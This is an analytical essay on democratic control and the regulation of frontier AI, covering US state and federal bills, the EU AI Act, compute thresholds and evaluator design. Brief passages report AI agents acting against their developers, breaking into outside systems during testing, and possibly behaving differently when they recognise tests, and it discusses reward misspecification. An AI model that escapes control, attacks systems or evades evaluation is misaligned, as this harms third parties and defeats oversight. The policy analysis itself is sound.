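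Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree more deeply. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and argue that restricting who may build it would concentrate power and make society more fragile. They would rather strengthen defences against misuse, for example in computer security. The incidents of 2026, in which agents acted against their makers' wishes inside the companies, count against the most relaxed reading of this view. But the incidents also exposed weak defences, which Narayanan and Kapoor would want to repair regardless of what Congress does about developers.

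Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, accepts that competition makes AI dangerous and that regulation is the remedy. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting Amodei design it. He grants that Amodei has a conscience, but says that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's share sale. Karpf expects evaluators with desks at Anthropic to fail unless a government backs them. He argues that evaluators paid a fraction of what the staff around them earn will eventually apply for jobs there, and that the money to match staff pay would come from people with a stake in Anthropic. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001.

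Karpf is less fair when he writes that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. The September essay already called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies, and Heck asked for a law the same day. This does not resolve Karpf's concern about who writes the rules. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would take the decision about pace away from both developers and national governments and give it to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity.

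## Why should the public decide, and can a public movement change the law?

Hibbard had argued for public control of AI long before Karpf and Landemore. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) started from Thomas Hobbes's idea that ethics is a social contract that self-interested people accept in order to cooperate. He thought this contract had slowly become more equal as most countries gave up slavery and many replaced monarchs with elected governments. He attributed the trend partly to people having roughly equal intelligence. Machines far more intelligent than people would end that equality, and their values would largely define the next contract.

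He then argued that politics must settle what those values are. When an ethical dispute has high stakes, people use whatever power they have to win it. In a democracy, voters get their way on issues they care about, and lobbyists usually get their way on the rest. Hibbard concluded that the "critical issue" was to educate the public and build a broad movement for regulation, like the environmental and consumer safety movements. He also wanted governments to spread the rules through treaties and to fund research that followed the rules, so that it could outcompete outlaw projects.

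This argument shows that people will fight over powerful AI politically, but not that the majority ought to win, since dictators also settle disputes by political means. Hibbard preferred democracy for two other reasons. He thought democracies had dealt better than authoritarian governments with war, famine, disease and poverty. He also appealed to the consent of the governed, the principle in the US Declaration of Independence that governments get their just powers from the people they rule. That principle applies to what he predicted, because a machine that ran much of society would be a kind of government, whoever owned it.

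Hibbard assumed that liberal democracies would build intelligent machines first. That leaves out China, where companies such as DeepSeek train powerful models and citizens can't freely organise a movement to regulate them.

### The objection from public ignorance

Yudkowsky wrote on 29 May 2003 that there was "no divine right of democracy". He thought democracy had "known bugs" that would be fatal in dealing with superintelligence, and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard replied the next day that people would have to decide for themselves whether they trusted their elected representatives or SIAI.

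Yudkowsky's example of such a bug was Hibbard's own proposal to reward AIs for signs of human happiness. He wrote that an AI could satisfy this reward by making quintillions of tiny mannequins, and that the AI would appear to work well until it was powerful enough to make them. He added that if he were in the habit of trying to pass regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's design. Hibbard took this as a call to ban reinforcement learning and said such a ban would ensure safety "by eliminating intelligence".

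The exchange supports Yudkowsky's worry about Congress, but not his confidence in himself. If Congress had followed Hibbard's advice in 2003, it might have required developers to use a dangerous reward. Banning reinforcement learning would have outlawed a method that all the leading developers now use.

Even if researchers know more than voters, that alone doesn't give them the right to decide for voters. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy" and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Similarly, a surgeon who knows which operation a patient needs must still get the patient's consent before performing it.

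Estlund accepts that some people have better judgement than others, and he defends democracy partly because he expects it to decide better than chance would. But he holds that power over people needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. AI is a clear case. Agar and Yudkowsky had both studied the dangers of superintelligence, but Agar compared the risk to that of a morning jog, while Yudkowsky expects everyone to die.

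Jason Brennan, another political philosopher, makes the best case for the other side in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argues that people have a right to competent decisions when the state uses force against them, just as a defendant has a right to a jury that listens to the evidence. Most voters know little about politics, because one vote almost never changes a result and learning takes effort. He would therefore consider giving extra votes, or the only votes, to people who pass a test of basic political knowledge, if that worked better than democracy.

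Brennan's argument counts against letting an uninformed majority write technical rules for AI, but it doesn't give developers the right to decide instead. He wants a public procedure to pick out competent people, and no such procedure picked the founders of AI companies. Training a neural network also requires different knowledge from judging how much danger strangers should face in return for better medicine. At most, his argument favours a body of experts that voters set up and then leave alone, as many countries do with central banks. Hibbard's agency could be such a body.

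### A right to a say and a safer result

Hibbard claimed both that nobody may expose people to a grave risk without giving them a say and that public control makes AI safer. These claims need different support. A well-informed public might vote to gamble on superintelligence. The vote would respect everyone's right to a say, but the superintelligence could still kill them. If a company built a superintelligence without asking the public and it turned out to be safe, people could still fairly complain that the company had gambled with their lives.

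The claim about rights needs to be narrowed. Every driver puts other people at risk without their permission, and requiring consent from everyone at risk would stop nearly all activity. The claim is more plausible if "a say" means a vote for the people who set the limits, and if it applies only to very large risks. Anthropic's own prospectus warns of existential risks to humanity, which puts its business in that category.

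This narrower claim is hard to reject, but it creates a problem for Hibbard. American voters can't consent on behalf of people in India or Kenya, who would face the same danger from an American superintelligence. His movement would have to be international, as he partly recognised when he asked for treaties.

The claim that public control would make AI safer depends on evidence that public opinion can change the law and that the resulting law works.

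### When public opinion beats organised interests

In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known test of whether American voters get what they want. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes in US policy between 1981 and 2002, and recorded whether the government made each change within four years. They compared the outcomes with the preferences of people in the middle of the income range and of affluent people (at the 90th percentile), and with the positions of major interest groups. After they accounted for the affluent and the interest groups, average citizens' preferences had almost no measurable effect. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time.

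Critics replied that average citizens may do better than this suggests, because they usually want what the affluent want. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found in the same data that the middle class and the affluent agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way only 53% of the time. This is a serious objection to the claim that only the rich count, but it doesn't change the 43% figure, which partly reflects how hard it is to change any American law.

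*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, is a more useful guide to AI. Culpepper studied rules on company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters cared about these rules, so politicians deferred to managers' expertise, and managers usually got what they wanted through lobbying and informal committees. Culpepper calls this "quiet politics". On subjects that voters followed closely, such as executive pay, politicians had to worry about losing votes, and business lost much of its advantage.

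This is very close to what Hibbard claimed in 2005, but it adds case studies as support. Still, a few cases in four countries can't establish a general law, and attention may fade before officials write the detailed rules. In later work with Kathleen Thelen, Culpepper himself argued that platform companies such as Amazon can draw political power from customers who like their services. An AI company with hundreds of millions of users might do the same.

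### What Americans tell pollsters

Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than half of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In the same poll, 74% said they didn't trust the leaders of AI companies, and 91% thought the country should establish safety guardrails for AI systems.

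Few policies get 91% support, and this one does partly because supporting "guardrails" doesn't commit anyone to a specific policy. Amodei could agree with it, and so could a senator who wants only to override state laws with a weak national one. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on superhuman AI, asked a more specific question when it polled 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it.

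The wording of a poll can reverse its result when people know little about a bill. In 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that most Californian voters supported SB 1047, a state bill on AI safety. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found more opponents than supporters after telling voters that the bill could make small start-ups pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't obey "state bureaucrats". So polls are good evidence that Americans are worried about AI and distrust its makers, but not that they want any particular law. Polls also show little about how much people care, which matters most on Culpepper's account.

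### Bills that grew weaker on the way to becoming law

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, with support from actors' unions and some AI researchers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several of California's Democratic members of Congress opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models would give people a false sense of security, since smaller models could also be dangerous.

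Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and in September 2025 he signed a milder bill, SB 53, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which Assemblymember Alex Bores co-wrote, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after its sponsors agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

| State | What the legislature first passed | What became law |
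|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1047: developers must be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, and not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | SB 53: developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents and not punish whistleblowers; fines of up to $1 million |
| New York | RAISE Act: no release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm; fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations | RAISE Act as amended: publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

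Both states passed a law, but neither law kept the rule against releasing a dangerous model. Lobbying is a plausible cause, because companies fought that rule hardest and the governors negotiated changes largely in private. The governors had other reasons too, including fear that companies would leave and doubt about how anyone could judge an "unreasonable" risk. Still, the pattern fits Culpepper's theory fairly well, because legislators voted in public for strong bills that sounded popular, and the details changed once fewer people were watching.

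The defeat of SB 1047 led to the academic report on which Wiener based SB 53, and SB 53 became the model for New York's law. A campaign can therefore lose its first bill and still help produce a weaker law a year later. How much the campaign contributed to SB 53 is less clear, because the law mostly requires what the leading developers had already promised to do.

### The fight over overriding state laws

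AI companies that dislike having 50 different sets of state rules have asked Congress to override them, which lawyers call preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year freeze on most state AI regulation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the freeze. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, recalled the vote in 2026 as a defeat for "Big AI". He also wrote one of the bills that the Senate blocked in September 2026.

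Opposition to the freeze was weaker than the near-unanimous vote suggests, because several senators who supported the freeze voted to remove it once they knew it would fail. Superintelligence had little to do with the result. State officials of both parties wanted to keep their powers, parents' groups wanted states to protect children online, and musicians wanted protection from AI imitations. Together they beat some of the world's richest companies, which supports Hibbard's belief that an engaged public can defeat lobbyists. Their win also suggests that a movement may need allies who care about different harms.

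President Trump tried another route in December 2025, directing the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court. In Congress, supporters of preemption began offering more in return. A House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft would have spared some transparency laws, such as the one Illinois lawmakers had just passed. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told the paper that the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling".

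By September, Senate negotiators were going further. Their draft would have overridden state laws, but it would also have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In 2025, supporters of preemption had offered no federal safety rules. State laws and the fight to keep them seem to have forced supporters of a national standard to concede more, although AI incidents over the summer had also made senators more willing to regulate.

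### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, political funds that can raise and spend unlimited amounts, tried to influence the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. It began with about $100 million, including $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stronger safeguards, and its donors include Amodei, who gave $1 million. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit linked to Public First but barred it from spending the money on elections.

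The biggest contest was the June primary for a safe Democratic seat in New York City, where Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act, was running. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

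If Leading the Future hoped to show other politicians that regulating AI would end their careers, the election was a poor demonstration, because voters chose one supporter of AI safety over another. Public First outspent its opponents by almost two to one and still lost. The spending on both sides may have affected the result, since nobody knows how Bores would have done without it.

Sledge finds that the networks pulled back after spending $50.7 million on primaries. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular AI had become. In the South Carolina Senate race, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. In total, AI super PACs spent $79 million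 on 68 House and Senate seats.

Most of the Republicans that either network backed in close races lost, but Democrats won both chambers that night, so many of those Republicans would probably have lost anyway. In an AP-NORC poll a month earlier, only 17% of adults approved of Trump's handling of the cost of living.

Local votes are better evidence of feeling about AI itself, because the ballot questions named the subject. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day, although residents may have objected to noise or electricity bills rather than to what AI models can do. The elections suggest that AI is no longer quiet politics. Sam Altman, whose company's president was among the largest donors to Leading the Future, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

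### Two bills that single senators stopped

In September 2026 two senators tried to pass AI safety bills by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, went first on 16 September with his AI Emergency Button Act. It would have required every advanced AI model on sale in the United States to have a "kill switch". Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that companies, not the government, would have decided when to use it.

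Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected that the requirement was too open-ended and might cover search engines or software that checks prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead, but Kennedy refused because another study would mean more delay. Paul's concern about scope was reasonable, but the Senate could have addressed it with a narrower definition. The bill's more basic weakness was that a company under pressure from rivals might be slow to switch off its own product.

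Warner's bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, was much stronger. He asked the Senate to pass it on 29 September, the day Trump signed the accord with the AI companies. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes its main provisions:

- An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls.
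- Frontier developers would have safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release.
- They would report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

In July, Warner proposed government testing with a voluntary system for reporting incidents. After AI agents broke into outside systems over the summer, he made the reports mandatory.

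Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also insisted that federal rules deal with the patchwork of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily during a race with China. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, asked whether companies approaching the biggest share offerings in history would really regulate themselves at the expense of shareholders' profit.

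Cruz was negotiating a different bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that morning that their talks had stalled and that no committee would act before the election. Two weeks earlier, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal had pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

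The two blocked bills show how easily a few people can stop a popular idea. The Senate never voted on them, so they don't show that a majority of senators opposed regulation. Party leaders could have scheduled an ordinary debate and chose not to. The voluntary accord probably made that choice easier, because it gave politicians something to cite when they declined to pass a law. When reporters asked the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, about legislation that day, he talked about the industry's "statement of principles" and promised only further deliberation. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, reports that Warner did not expect Congress to return until after the election.

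### What campaigners for a pause or a ban have achieved

Most of the groups that opposed preemption want ordinary rules for AI, but a smaller part of the movement wants developers to stop. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer paused.

PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands two months later, campaigns for an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can build them safely. Its protests have been small, often with a few dozen people. Its clearest success is in Britain, where it organised the parliamentarians' letter to Google about the Seoul promises. The letter got a public reply but led to no penalty. No government has adopted the treaty PauseAI wants.

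The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with a Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and there is "strong public buy-in". The second condition is a modern form of Hibbard's consent of the governed, and it would keep the ban in place even if every scientist were satisfied but the public was not. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

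Such a broad list shows that the idea appeals to people who agree on little else, but signing a statement takes a minute, and the signers may not change their vote over it. The statement did help to make a ban respectable. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and other lawmakers introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The campaigners can take some credit for having a proposal ready, but the bill came after AI agents had attacked outside companies, which may have persuaded lawmakers more than any petition did.

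The bill has not passed. Developers slowed some of their training that autumn, but Anthropic and OpenAI attributed their delays to security, alignment and the behaviour of their own models. Protesters may have made these decisions easier to defend in public, but nothing suggests that the protests caused them.

### After the election

Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and plan to introduce many bills on AI systems and data centres when they take over in January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). The outgoing Republican Congress had mostly promoted AI and declined to restrict it.

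Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the post of majority leader, published an AI plan as part of his campaign. Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* that the senator wants compulsory independent evaluation of the leading AI companies and liability for the harm their products cause. He says the American people should decide how AI develops, rather than a few technology leaders. Hibbard made almost the same argument in 2005, when hardly any politician would have risked it. Van Hollen now expects it to win him votes from other senators, which is a sign that public concern has reached Congress.

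The pressure grew in late November with reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic feared their own unreleased models. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) collects the reactions. Mark Kelly of Arizona asked for independent examiners inside the companies, while Sanders wanted Congress to pause advanced AI immediately. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the party's growing concern with the gravest dangers.

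None of this guarantees a law. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and Trump can veto any bill Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need many Republicans to join them. Some Republicans, such as Kennedy and Hawley, want binding rules, but the parties still disagree about state laws, and Democrats disagree among themselves about whether to regulate advanced AI or stop it.

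Voters' anger may also produce laws about something other than safety. Hibbard predicted in 2005 that once people took intelligent machines seriously, many threats and opportunities would compete for attention, and he put mass unemployment at the top of his list. Congress could limit data centres and help people who lose their jobs without regulating the training of superintelligence. Campaigners who want safety rules will need to turn a general dislike of AI into specific demands, and keep people interested while Congress works out the details.

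The public may not have long to act, especially in a fast takeoff. Hibbard hoped for some warning, because he thought a superintelligence would need to learn through long contact with people, which would be hard to hide. But companies can now test their strongest models internally before the public knows what those models can do, and voters have learned of some dangers only from leaks and disclosures. Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to leave the matter until next year.

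## What would an AI regulator do?

People who win votes for AI regulation still have to decide what the law should say. On 26 May 2003, Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to "name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable," that would make a safe outcome more likely if the government tried to enforce it. He said that no supporter of regulation had yet met this challenge, and that many people had called for regulation but he had never heard anyone call for a particular one.

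The complaint still applies. ARI, an American advocacy group that wants stronger AI safeguards, says that most proposals for governing frontier AI start from principles, and that "principles alone seldom make for useful legislative text".

### Hibbard's draft

Hibbard answered three days later with a rule and a plan for enforcing it. He warned that he had no experience of politics, security or law enforcement, and that professionals would have to improve on his ideas. The rule covered any machine that could perform at least N mathematical operations per second and that learned, meaning that its responses to inputs changed over time. The machine's only initial value had to be "human happiness". Experts in human behaviour would train a separate program to recognise happy faces and voices, and its output would determine what counted as happiness.

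He guessed that N should be about 10¹⁵, or a million billion. He wanted a number high enough to allow weather forecasting and low enough to exclude anything much more intelligent than a person. Owners of harmless learning programs that needed more speed could apply for exemptions, and inspectors would check how they used the programs. Courts would settle disputes with the help of expert witnesses.

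Hibbard proposed two ways to enforce this. In the strict version, only a government project like the Manhattan Project could build learning machines above the limit. Several designs could compete within the project, and the national academies of engineering and science would oversee the review of each one. The project would have so much money that talented designers would have little reason to work for outlaws. In the less strict version, private projects could get licences too. Inspectors would work inside each licensed design team, and the designers would have to convince the inspectors that their design complied.

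Hibbard would have had regulators find illegal projects by watching hardware and people. Computer chips were everywhere, but few factories made them, so the government could make manufacturers build a lock into every chip faster than a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of N. The lock would detect when someone had joined many chips together to work on one problem, and would stop them unless the owner had an inspection certificate. The government could also ban open sales of such chips and reserve them for inspected computer centres. An ambitious project also needs many people, and some will quarrel, take bribes or inform on the others. Treaties would ban military use of learning machines above the limit and create inspectorates like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons.

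Hibbard also listed events that could wreck the plan. Someone might invent a computer that performed 10³⁰ operations per second for $100 million, or reach human-level intelligence with only 10¹¹ operations per second. Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire a team of geniuses. Hibbard admitted that no plan could meet every contingency.

### The rule that fails and the rules that survive

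Yudkowsky objected that an AI following the value rule could mass-produce tiny mannequins because they look happy. A drug that made people look blissful would also satisfy the rule. Hibbard replied that only a crude machine reacting to immediate rewards would behave like this. An intelligent one would build a model of the world and learn that happiness goes with family life, freedom, friends and enough to eat. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

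The reply fails because an AI could understand happiness without wanting people to be happy. It could know that a mannequin feels nothing and still make mannequins, since its rewards come from a program that scores faces and voices. A better model of the world would only help it find easier ways to score well. Hibbard's rule gives the machine nothing to care about except the score, so it would not care about people the way Hibbard cared about his wife.

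His better argument was that Yudkowsky's objection applies to any value defined in terms of things a machine can observe, and that SIAI avoided it only by leaving its own value words undefined, which left a loophole for anyone who wanted one. A legislature that tries to write an AI's values into law does have to choose between a rule that inspectors can check but a machine can satisfy in the wrong way, and a rule that means the right thing but that nobody can check.

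The rest of the draft doesn't depend on happiness. Licences, embedded inspectors, chip controls and an international inspectorate could serve any safety standard. The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows what the standard should be, because an unconvinced inspector then refuses the licence, and the licensing rule works as a ban until the designers have a good argument. Inspectors may accept bad arguments, but this is a reason to choose them carefully.

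Hibbard therefore met half of the challenge. A government could have enforced his speed limit in 2003, but the value rule he attached to it might have made AI more dangerous. Later proposals have kept the enforcement measures without the value rule. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* examines a model bill from the Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, that includes hardware monitoring, emergency powers, whistleblower protection, and civil and criminal liability.

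### How much computing should trigger the rules?

Hibbard's limit applies to a machine's speed, while current laws impose duties based on the total computation used to train a model. This is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the amount above which a duty applies is called a *compute threshold*. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP for general-purpose models, which can do many different kinds of task. A model above this threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which the European Commission explains as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with equal impact.

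A machine running at Hibbard's limit would need 10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 317 years, to reach the European threshold. His limit must have looked generous in 2003. He expected machine intelligence to appear first in something like a supercomputer of the time, which ran at 4 × 10¹³ operations per second and would have needed almost 8,000 years to reach the threshold.

Nvidia rates its H100 chip, which went on sale in 2022, at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training, 1% below Hibbard's limit. Nvidia's later B200 is more than twice as fast, so a single B200 would break the rule. About 3,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over three months. His proposed ban on open sales would suit today's hardware even less, since it started at 10¹² operations per second or lower and a PlayStation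 5 runs at about 10¹³.

A fixed threshold therefore covers more harmless machines as hardware improves. It can also miss dangerous ones, because researchers keep getting the same ability from less computation. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of language ability was halving about every eight months. If that continued for four years, a model that once took 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 1.6 × 10²³, far below the threshold.

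The AI Act allows for both errors. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it, and a developer can argue that a model above it is harmless. The framework that Amodei's company published in June 2026 uses the same threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP but covers only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending.

VandeHei and Allen report a complaint by White House adviser David Sacks that fixed compliance costs can't work for the many small custom models businesses now use. The size test partly addresses this complaint, but it would also exempt a small company that found a way to build a dangerous model with far less computation, which was one of Hibbard's wild cards. A threshold based on what a model can do would catch that company, but only after someone had trained and tested the model. Computation is a poor measure of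 danger, but officials can know it in advance, so it is useful for deciding whom to inspect first.

### Two designs for an agency

The AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later. On 2 August 2026, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained the power to enforce those duties. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. Amendments have postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

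In November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for an American law: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI, and limits on the pace of progress generally. He called them an early outline, and they leave out some things a statute would need.

| Task | EU AI Act | Amodei's November principles |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will | Not among the five |
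| Risk assessment | Developer assesses and reduces systemic risks | Developer does so whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally |
| Testing | Developer tests; the AI Office may run its own evaluation | A government agency or a licensed organisation must test |
| Audit | AI Office may demand documents and access to the model | Evaluators work inside each company |
| Incident reports | To the AI Office | To the public |
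| Approval | Not required | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to improve later ones |
| Power to stop | Commission may have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Government may block release, training or internal use |
| Penalties | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not among the five |

The order of a regulator's tasks matters. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the apparent list of obligations in OpenAI's policy blueprint is really "a sequence with unstated prerequisites". An agency has to know that a model exists before it can test it, and it needs the test results to defend a decision to block the model.

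### Finding the models

To register a model, an agency needs to know who is training it, where, and with how much computation. It can check the amount of computation by estimating it in two ways. Training a typical language model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, so a model with 100 billion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ = 10²⁵ operations (FLOP). The agency can also calculate the total from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. If the two results differ by a factor of ten, someone has made a mistake or is hiding something.

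This works for companies that register. A developer that wants to avoid attention can spread training across several sites, or across countries that don't share records. Hibbard's locks were meant for such developers, and neither the AI Act nor Amodei's five principles includes anything as strong. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does support a Chip Security bill in Congress. Bills under that name would require exported AI chips to report their location, so officials could detect smuggling but couldn't see what an owner was doing with the chips.

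### Assessing the risk

A risk assessment needs information about what the model can do, which safeguards it has, who will use it, and what could go wrong. The company has most of this information and usually writes the assessment, so it judges its own work. The law can at least decide which dangers the assessment must cover. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), developers of the most advanced models must address weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its own framework in 2025, but it can't drop manipulation from its European duties in the same way. Anthropic's June framework leaves out manipulation but includes automated AI research, which isn't on the Commission's list.

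The two designs also differ in timing. The AI Act's duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, although a voluntary code of practice asks companies to assess risks throughout a model's life. Amodei would require an assessment when training begins and again before internal use. The summer's break-ins support his timing, because a check just before release comes too late for a model that does its damage during testing. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models were still under test when they attacked Hugging Face, after getting online through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software.

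Nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so for an early assessment the developer has to extrapolate from smaller models. Such an assessment is most likely to miss sudden jumps in ability.

### Testing

Safeguards can hide what a model can do, so a tester needs a version without them, the tools a skilled attacker would add, and enough time to use those tools. Tests of whether a model can help someone build weapons may require secret information, which gives government scientists an advantage over any company.

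Rare failures are hard to find even with full access. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. A tester who runs 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it. The tester would need to run about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, it will fail about 100 times daily. These figures assume that the model behaves the same way under test as in use, and a model that recognises tests may not.

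Testing can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than it can show that one is safe. It still catches common faults and obvious abilities, and a company that knows an outsider will test its model has a reason to test it first.

Under the AI Act, the developer does most of the testing. The AI Office can run its own evaluation if the developer's documents don't settle whether the developer complies, or if the Office's panel of 60 independent scientists warns of a systemic risk. The unit responsible had 36 staff in July by Stan's count, or 38 according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026), so it can't look closely at every new model. Amodei's proposal would make outside testing compulsory for each frontier model. Testing would then depend less on an official deciding to start an inquiry, but someone would have to find and license enough competent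 testers.

### Audit

Unlike a test of a model, an audit checks whether the company does what its safety documents say. An auditor needs internal messages, computer logs and private conversations with staff. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. A company that gives incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine, but an official reading documents in Brussels has to know what to ask for.

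Amodei would instead require every frontier developer to admit evaluators with roughly an employee's access, as Anthropic already does voluntarily. Such an evaluator can overhear that a safety test was skipped to meet a deadline, which no one would put in a letter. Hibbard proposed almost the same thing in 2003, except that his inspectors could refuse to approve a design. Amodei's evaluators would assess and verify the company's practices, and leave any order to the government.

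An embedded evaluator's usefulness depends on who chooses, pays and can dismiss them. Amodei's published principle covers evaluators' access but not these questions. A law could have the agency appoint the evaluators and pay them from a levy on all developers, so that no company hired or directly paid its own evaluator.

### Incident reports

Accident reports let an agency correct rules it got wrong. A reporting rule needs to define an incident, set a deadline, and require enough technical detail for other developers to avoid the same failure. The European code of practice gives companies that sign it two days to first report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach, and ten days for a death.

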